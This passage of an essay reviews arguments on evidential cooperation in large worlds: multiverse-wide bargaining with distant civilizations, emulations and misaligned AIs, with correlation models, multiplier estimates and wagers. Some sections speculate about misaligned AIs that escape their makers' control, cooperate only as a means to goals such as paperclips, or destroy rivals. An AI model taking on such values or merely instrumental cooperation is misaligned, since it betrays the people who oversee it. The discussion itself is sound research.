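Such bargains may still exist. In one of Oesterheld's examples, someone cares only about reducing suffering, but little suffering remains where they live. They can reduce it a little more, for a gain of 1 by their own values, or create a happy society rich in art and science, for a gain of 100 by the values of others. A hundredfold gain passes both thresholds. But the example assumes that we know what the others value, and perhaps few misaligned AIs value art.

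Superior knowledge is a further obstacle, because a superintelligent AI might work out in detail how evolved beings behave, and its own choice would then no longer be evidence about ours. Oesterheld illustrates the problem with a game in which players stand in a long line and each can either give $5 to the next person or take $2. A player who doesn't know their position can reason that the person before them will probably choose as they do, so giving is evidence that they will receive $5. But if everyone knows their position, the first player has no one to receive from and takes the $2. The second player foresees this and does the same, and so on down the line. An AI that knows it is too powerful to need anyone's help is in the same position as the first player.

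The players could avoid this result by committing to give before they learn their positions. Oesterheld expects AIs to do something similar, because they will probably think about superrationality before they know enough evolutionary psychology to estimate how many humans cooperate. That order is uncertain, since an AI that learns from its makers' writings could pick up decision theory and psychology at the same time. Oesterheld adds that AIs have source code that others can read and copy, so reasoning about correlated decisions may be more useful to them than to us. On balance, he thinks we should try to cooperate with them.

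*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* treats the correlation as a property of particular decisions, not of whole agents, so a very strange AI might still make the same choice as us about whether to cooperate. But Finnveden expects distant AIs to differ from us in the decisions they face as well as in their minds, and he thinks the case for cooperating with them is weaker than for evolved aliens. He says he might change his mind on reflection.

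If the case does hold, we could help distant misaligned AIs by building our own AI so that, if it turned out misaligned, it would pursue values they approve of. Finnveden finds it very difficult to say which changes would be improvements. Evolution offers little help, because misaligned AIs have goals their makers did not intend.

### Emulated brains and extinct civilizations

Some digital minds, such as whole brain emulations, would start out with evolved values. An emulation, or "em", is a program that reproduces a scanned brain closely enough to behave as the original did. Oesterheld's *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* relies largely on Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* to guess how a society of ems would change. Ems could actually play the donation game with nineteen copies of themselves. Most would also deal regularly with recent copies, so they would have practical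 reasons to take correlated decisions seriously.

Selection would then alter their values. Ems willing to make short-lived copies would soon outnumber those who refused. Like intelligent clones, ems might come to care more about the survival of a clan of copies than about any single copy. They might care more about animals because they would not need to farm them, and less about nature because its destruction would threaten them less. Hanson expects ems to be poor by our standards and suggests that this would make them more patriotic, religious and respectful of authority. Oesterheld believes that such arguments should shift probabilities "by single percentage points at most", since predicting ems is hard even on Earth.

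Extinction could change the distribution of values more directly. In Oesterheld's *Civilizational filters and distribution of values in the multiverse*, a filter is any step that few civilizations survive. Filters early in the history of life only make civilizations rarer, but late ones favor some values over others. If weapons of mass destruction eliminate most civilizations, for example, the survivors will tend to be peaceful. If peaceful and warlike civilizations are equally common at first, and 60% of the peaceful ones and 20% of the warlike ones survive, three quarters of the survivors will be peaceful. Dangers that require large-scale coordination, such as climate change, would favor civilizations that coordinate well, while asteroids would have little effect on which values survive.

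Losing control of AI also filters which civilizations' values persist, although the AI itself may survive and spread. Arms races make AI harder to control, so peaceful, careful and well-coordinated civilizations are more likely to stay in power. This partly answers the objection that AI will replace evolved values, because the civilizations that keep control and still hold such values should disproportionately be good cooperators. But Oesterheld's list of possible causes of peace includes democracy, tolerance, nuclear deterrence and global authoritarianism, which would accompany very different values.

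Civilizations also differ in how far they spread. If most never leave home, the few that do will control most of the resources. The first technological species on a planet may leave no room for a second, and early settlers of space may do the same to latecomers. Winners everywhere probably need language, science and large-scale trade, but a group can have all three and still be ruthless to outsiders, as colonial empires were. Competition between civilizations therefore favors cooperation within a group much more clearly than concern for everyone.

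*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* suggests that old civilizations may not expand much. Additional resources benefit them less and less, so cooperative societies may have no reason to colonize whole galaxies, which would explain why we see no sign of them. But a few exceptions could still hold most of the resources. If one civilization in a thousand expands and ends up with a million times the resources of each of the others, it holds about 99.9% of the total. The paper responds that an expansive civilization would already have filled our galaxy. However, the lack of visible civilizations is evidence against expansion only if advanced civilizations are common nearby, because if they are rare, the sky would look empty anyway.

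### Could competition make AIs cooperative?

The same paper argues that if AIs evolve, they will face the same pressure to cooperate as living things. In its example, a forager who finds more food than she can use loses little by sharing it, and the neighbor she saves may feed her when she finds too little. Foragers who never share die in their first run of bad luck. In the paper's simulations, players divide a pie, and the more cooperative ones get better partners afterwards. Offers settle at around half the pie, and rise above half when a good partner also increases the proposer's gains. Neither the example nor the simulations depend on biology. The paper adds that AIs based on neural networks could adopt moral solutions that evolution has already found, and that long lives might make them more cooperative.

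The argument applies only where evolution does. To evolve, AIs would have to make copies that inherit their traits, with differences that affect how many further copies they make. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025) contrasts "AI monotheism", in which one AI improves itself until it is vastly more intelligent, with "AI polytheism", in which many AIs compete. A single dominant AI has no rivals, and if it copies itself without errors, selection has nothing to act on. Competing AIs could evolve, but reciprocity also requires a good enough chance of meeting again, and an AI that can permanently destroy its rival does not risk losing future favors from it.

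Selection for cooperation might also fail to produce any concern for others. A comment on *When does competition lead to recognisable values* contrasts real friendship with cooperation that lasts only while it is useful, and points out that even the least intelligent people constantly update rules of thumb that stop working. A capable AI could presumably do this much better. It would also have less need for gratitude or guilt to keep exchanges going, because it could calculate the benefits of each exchange.

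Competition could therefore make it easier to predict how AIs treat one another without revealing what they ultimately want. An AI that treats its trading partners fairly might do so only to obtain more paperclips, and the compromise would then have to provide paperclips. Some evolved reciprocators may value fairness for its own sake, even in places they will never reach. An AI that cooperates only as a means to other goals has no such reason to care how fairly people on Earth treat each other.

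## Are the estimates good enough to change what anyone should do?

Research on evolution and human values gives us only rough guesses about what distant superrationalists want. A reader might reasonably conclude that we should ignore these guesses and serve our own values, which we at least know. Oesterheld considers this objection near the end of his paper and acknowledges that it seems impractical to work out whether multiverse-wide cooperation favors or opposes, for example, legal abortion or the death penalty.

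His main reply is that we do not know how common our own values are either. If his argument for cooperation works, we serve our own values best across the multiverse by maximizing the compromise utility function, which gives weight to everyone's values. Uncertainty about the other weights is a reason to favor our own values only if we are surer that ours are common. We would have that reason if everyone on Earth agreed, but people value many different things, and nothing suggests in advance that one's own values are the ones most likely to recur elsewhere.

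He adds that some acts help other superrationalists whatever they value. For example, if we make sure that future superintelligent AIs cooperate superrationally, those AIs can work out what distant agents want, probably much better than we can.

### Starting with values found on Earth

Nobody could calculate a multiverse-wide compromise before every decision, even with good data. Lukas Gloor, in CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (2018), therefore recommends cooperation heuristics, simple rules that approximate the compromise. One is to help other cooperators' values when a small sacrifice does a lot of good, and to avoid harming those values for small gains. He notes that this rule is sensible even for people who don't accept the argument about aliens.

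Gloor also sketches a more demanding procedure. It includes only value systems found on Earth, and weights each by how many of its adherents take multiverse-wide cooperation seriously and how influential they are. It then corrects for accidents of history using surveys of moral intuitions, perhaps including people who reject superrationality. Suppose that 60% of the people who take cooperation seriously focus on reducing suffering, partly because an organization with that focus spread the idea, while only 15% of people in a broad survey share that focus. The estimate for other civilizations should then probably move from 60% toward 15%. Evolutionary psychology could also help with this correction, since a value that natural selection favors should depend less on who happened to found which group.

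In the remaining steps, cooperators choose what to do. They ask adherents of each value system which projects matter most to them, change the projects to reduce harm to others, and pick work they can do better than other cooperators can. They draw lots to decide whether to study an unfamiliar value system, so that rare ones get some attention.

Gloor thinks we lose little by leaving out unknown aliens. Every additional value system takes a share of everyone's attention, and three are much easier to understand than three hundred. If we help only the values we know, that is also evidence that aliens help only the values they know. But we gain from this only if some aliens know values like ours. A value found only on Earth would get no help from aliens. Helping only known values therefore avoids guessing at exotic ones, but it still assumes that some human values recur elsewhere, which the argument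 from evolution was meant to support.

People with unusual values may also have no reason to follow the procedure, because they could gain nothing if every cooperator works on whatever most value systems favor. Gloor thinks it is safer to work on projects that both one's own values and others' support than on something one thinks worthless in the hope that others will do the same. He is not convinced that the idea has strong practical implications.

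### Estimating the gains

Treutlein's bargaining model can show which deals are worthwhile given each agent's probabilities for others' values and circumstances, but it doesn't supply those probabilities. In models of this kind, all agents usually start with the same probabilities and then update on their own values and circumstances. Two civilizations that start with different probabilities may aim at different compromises.

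Finnveden considers the narrower problem of how much ECL adds to the value of influencing how AI, including misaligned AI, treats distant civilizations. One way to influence this might be to avoid giving an AI spiteful values or an unwillingness to compromise. To simplify, he compares benefiting our own values by *x* units with benefiting a random distant civilization's values by 1 unit.

There are N civilizations. For each civilization i, v(i) measures how much we care about a benefit to its values, compared with an equal benefit to ours. v(i) is 1 if we care equally and 0 if we don't care at all. *f* is the average of v(i). Without ECL, we should help the random civilization if *x* is less than *f*.

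ECL adds the evidence that our choice provides about choices elsewhere. Let c(i) be the probability that civilization i's choice follows ours, with its choice otherwise independent. If civilization i benefits itself by *x*, this is worth *x* × v(i) to us. If it helps a random civilization instead, this is worth *f* to us. Adding up over all civilizations, helping others is better when

*f* × (sum of c(i)) > *x* × (sum of c(i) × v(i)).

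Now let *a* be our average influence on other civilizations, weighted by how much their values overlap with ours, and *b* the average weighted by how much they do not. ECL then multiplies the value of helping a random civilization by

1 + (*b*/*a*) × (1 − *f*)/*f*.

Finnveden guesses that the overlap is 18%, so *f* = 0.18. He also guesses that we correlate a third as strongly with civilizations that don't share our values as with those that do, so *b*/*a* = 1/3. These guesses give a multiplier of about 2.5, so we should be willing to give up as much as 0.45 units of our own to provide a random civilization with 1 unit, compared with 0.18 without ECL. He suspects that after much more thought he would choose a multiplier between 1.5 and 10.

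The multiplier depends heavily on the guesses for both the overlap and *b*/*a*. If *b*/*a* is 1/3, the multiplier is 1.5 with an overlap of 40% and 10 with an overlap of about 3.6%. ECL matters more when the overlap is small because we would otherwise care so little about helping. If the overlap stays at 18% but *b*/*a* is only 1/100, the multiplier is 1.05, and ECL changes almost nothing. Finnveden says he feels "pretty clueless" about *b*/*a*.

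He also assumes that other civilizations face a similar choice, with similar benefits and drawbacks, an assumption he considers a bit shaky. He doesn't estimate how valuable this kind of work would be without ECL, so even a tenfold increase in its value might not make it a priority.

Others have made guesses of similar size. According to *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a February 2024 list of answers to objections, Oesterheld thinks acting on ECL is about as good for his values as multiplying his resources, and those of agents in his position who share his values, by 1.5 to 5. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guessed that having all the answers about ECL would be worth 5–10% as much as having all the answers about alignment, though he later thought some of the numbers behind this guess were too low. Both have thought hard about the subject, but their estimates are judgments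 rather than measurements.

### Whose values to estimate

Which agents we are estimating matters a great deal. Suppose an act sets our values back 1 unit and gives another value system 10, and agents with those other values can do the same for us. For simplicity, the units are comparable and every agent counts equally. If we act, each correlated agent who shares our values also acts, at a loss of 1 to our values, and each correlated agent with the other values acts to give us 10. We gain if the other value system is more than a tenth as common as ours among correlated agents.

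Suppose each cooperative act gives the other side 10 units of value and the actor's side loses 1. If 300 of 1,000 correlated agents share our values and 60 have the other values, we lose 300 units and gain 600. But if 950 share our values and only 5 have the other values, we lose 950 and gain 50. In that case, the act would be worthwhile only if it gave the other side more than 190 times what the actor's side loses.

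Both results are compatible with the same facts about superrationalists in general. If our values were only twice as common as the other system among all superrationalists, the trade would look excellent. But if superrationalists who share our values were also 95 times as likely to correlate with us as those who have the other values, the trade would fail, as it does with the second set of numbers. So even if Oesterheld is right that our own values have no special status among superrationalists in general, they may have one among those whose decisions correlate with ours.

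In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), Jim Buhler fully accepts the theory behind ECL but argues that it should change a person's priorities only if many correlated agents have different values, the person can find out what those values are and how common each one is, and the person knows how to serve them. He mainly disputes the second of these conditions.

Buhler argues that agents' decisions correlate only if they have compatible decision theories and reach the same beliefs about whether they are correlated. To reach the same beliefs, they must have seen similar evidence and processed it in similar ways. Human reasoning is too erratic for this to happen easily, since a person might respond differently to the same argument depending on her mood or who presents it. Even so, her choice after lunch is much more likely to correlate with her choice before lunch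 than with that of a random superrationalist elsewhere in the multiverse.

He compares correlated decisions to animals that look and behave exactly alike, which usually share a common origin and only rarely result from convergent evolution. He expects that correlated decisions likewise usually come from shared experiences, genes or mental architecture. These also shape what agents value, so most agents whose decisions correlate with ours would have roughly our values.

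If Buhler is right, even a perfect account of what evolved superrationalists value would not describe the few who correlate with us. Correlated agents with different values would have reached similar decisions by some unusual route, and he sees no reason to expect their values to be typical. Predicting those values would require simulations detailed enough to track tiny causes, which would probably take more resources than the trade is worth. He thinks that until someone finds better evidence, we should assume that following the compromise means doing what we would have done anyway.

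*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* is more hopeful, suggesting that even if we can cooperate with only a narrow set of agents, their values might be roughly representative of all evolved civilizations and their digital descendants, whose values are easier to study. Buhler rejects this assumption, and nobody has evidence that would settle the question.

The comparison with animals is weaker than it looks. All animals on Earth are related, so common descent could explain any resemblance between them. Civilizations in distant regions of space have no common ancestors, and even an exact copy of someone there would have arisen independently. (Branches of a quantum multiverse could be an exception.) Buhler can still plausibly argue that similar histories produce both similar decisions and similar values, but near-copies of us should be far rarer than other evolved reasoners. Suppose the others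 are a million times as numerous, and every near-copy matches our choice while only one in a thousand of the others does so because of a correlation. The others would still provide a thousand times as many matching choices. The figure of one in a thousand is invented, however, and the true one could be far smaller. Buhler also treats correlation as either present or absent, for simplicity, whereas Oesterheld's case can rely on very many weak correlations.

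When Buhler posted his argument in October 2025, he already disagreed with parts of it or thought they needed more justification. He says he put his views more strongly than he held them, and he considers DiGiovanni's case the better version.

DiGiovanni also expects agents to correlate much more with those who share their values. He applies his doubts about ECL to humans and early AIs, and thinks they probably apply to advanced superintelligences too. So even if we leave the details to AI, as Oesterheld suggests, a superintelligence might learn exactly what aliens value and still gain little by helping them, because knowing their values doesn't make their decisions correlate with its own. In Finnveden's model, DiGiovanni's view corresponds to a low *b*/*a*. He later wrote in *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform* that his argument basically holds up, though he doesn't consider the topic very important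 compared with others.

Influence might also run in only one direction. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* gives an example in which Alice influences Bob, Bob influences Charlie, and Charlie influences Alice, all through correlation alone. If Alice helps Bob, whom she influences, Bob's matching choice is to help Charlie, and Alice gets nothing from Bob. If she helps Charlie, who influences her, Bob's matching choice is to help Alice. She should therefore help Charlie, which means she needs to know Charlie's values, even though her decisions may give her no direct evidence about what Charlie decides.

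### Committing to cooperate in advance

Distant agents may also have completely different options from ours, so it is unclear what a matching choice would be. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* mentions unpublished work arguing that this problem makes ECL irrelevant. The paper responds that agents can first make a general commitment to serve the combined values of everyone they cooperate with. This commitment might occur naturally to many kinds of agents, who would all be in a fairly similar position when deciding whether to make it. They could then do quite different things and still cooperate.

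Committing now to help others later may not work, at least for humans, because intending to help doesn't make one's future self do it. The later self will face a particular choice, perhaps one that offers much more to other values than to its own. Its decision will be evidence mainly about agents who face the same kind of choice, and it will already know whether the earlier self made the commitment. An ideal agent could avoid this problem by changing its values and arranging to change them back if the argument turned out to be mistaken.

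People can only push themselves in the right direction, for example by spending time among those with different values. How to do that depends on a person's circumstances, which brings back the problem that the general commitment was supposed to avoid. Such decisions are also hard to reverse, which is a serious drawback when the argument for them is so uncertain.

### Can a wager settle it?

In 2018, Treutlein proposed three wagers for acting on the idea despite such doubts. The case for cooperation assumes that the universe is large, that the right decision theory takes correlations into account, and that our choices correlate with those of agents who are not our copies. If these assumptions are true, our choices are evidence about what far more agents choose, so more is at stake. Someone who wants as much value as possible might therefore act as if the assumptions were true, even if they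 are probably false.

Oesterheld gives an example in a comment on Gloor's post. On one view of correlation, ten correlated agents share my values and none have different ones. On a broader view, a million share my values and 200,000 have different ones. If I cooperate in the same trade as before, my values lose 10 units on the first view. On the second, they lose a million and gain two million, for a net gain of a million. Even at a probability of 1%, the broader view contributes an expected gain of 10,000, far more than the possible loss of 10.

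But on another possible broad view, a million correlated agents share my values and only 5,000 have different ones. Cooperating would then lose a million and gain 50,000, a net loss of 950,000. If this view is even slightly more than 5% likelier than Oesterheld's second view, the wager favors not cooperating. A comment on Finnveden's post argues more generally that a wager for correlating with agents who are not exact copies is not a wager for correlating with agents who have different values. The comment notes that Treutlein recognized that agents who are not exact copies could still largely share one's values.

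A larger total number of correlated agents cannot turn a bad trade into a good one, because it multiplies the losses as well as the gains. Buhler suggests the gains might be large even if very few of these agents have different values, as long as the total is enormous, but the losses would grow by the same factor. Gloor similarly rejects a simple wager based on the number of agents our decisions affect, since more participants also mean more values to serve.

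### Helping many value systems at once

*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* recommends leaving the details to the future and, for now, favoring acts that probably help a wide range of agents and sacrifice little of what one values. Examples are making advanced AI cooperative, whether or not it is aligned, and being more pluralistic about morality. Buhler doubts that such easy opportunities exist.

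Helping distant agents broadly is still more promising than serving one particular alien value. In the earlier example, where 95% of correlated agents share our values, the required ratio falls from 190 to 19 if an act benefits all of the 5% who disagree with us and they can do the same for us. We also need to know less about what any of them want. But a ratio of 19 is still hard to meet, and work on making AI cooperative might compete with work on aligning it. At present, we might reasonably use guesses about distant values to choose between two projects that are about equally good by our own values, but the guesses are too weak to justify a large sacrifice for any particular distant value.
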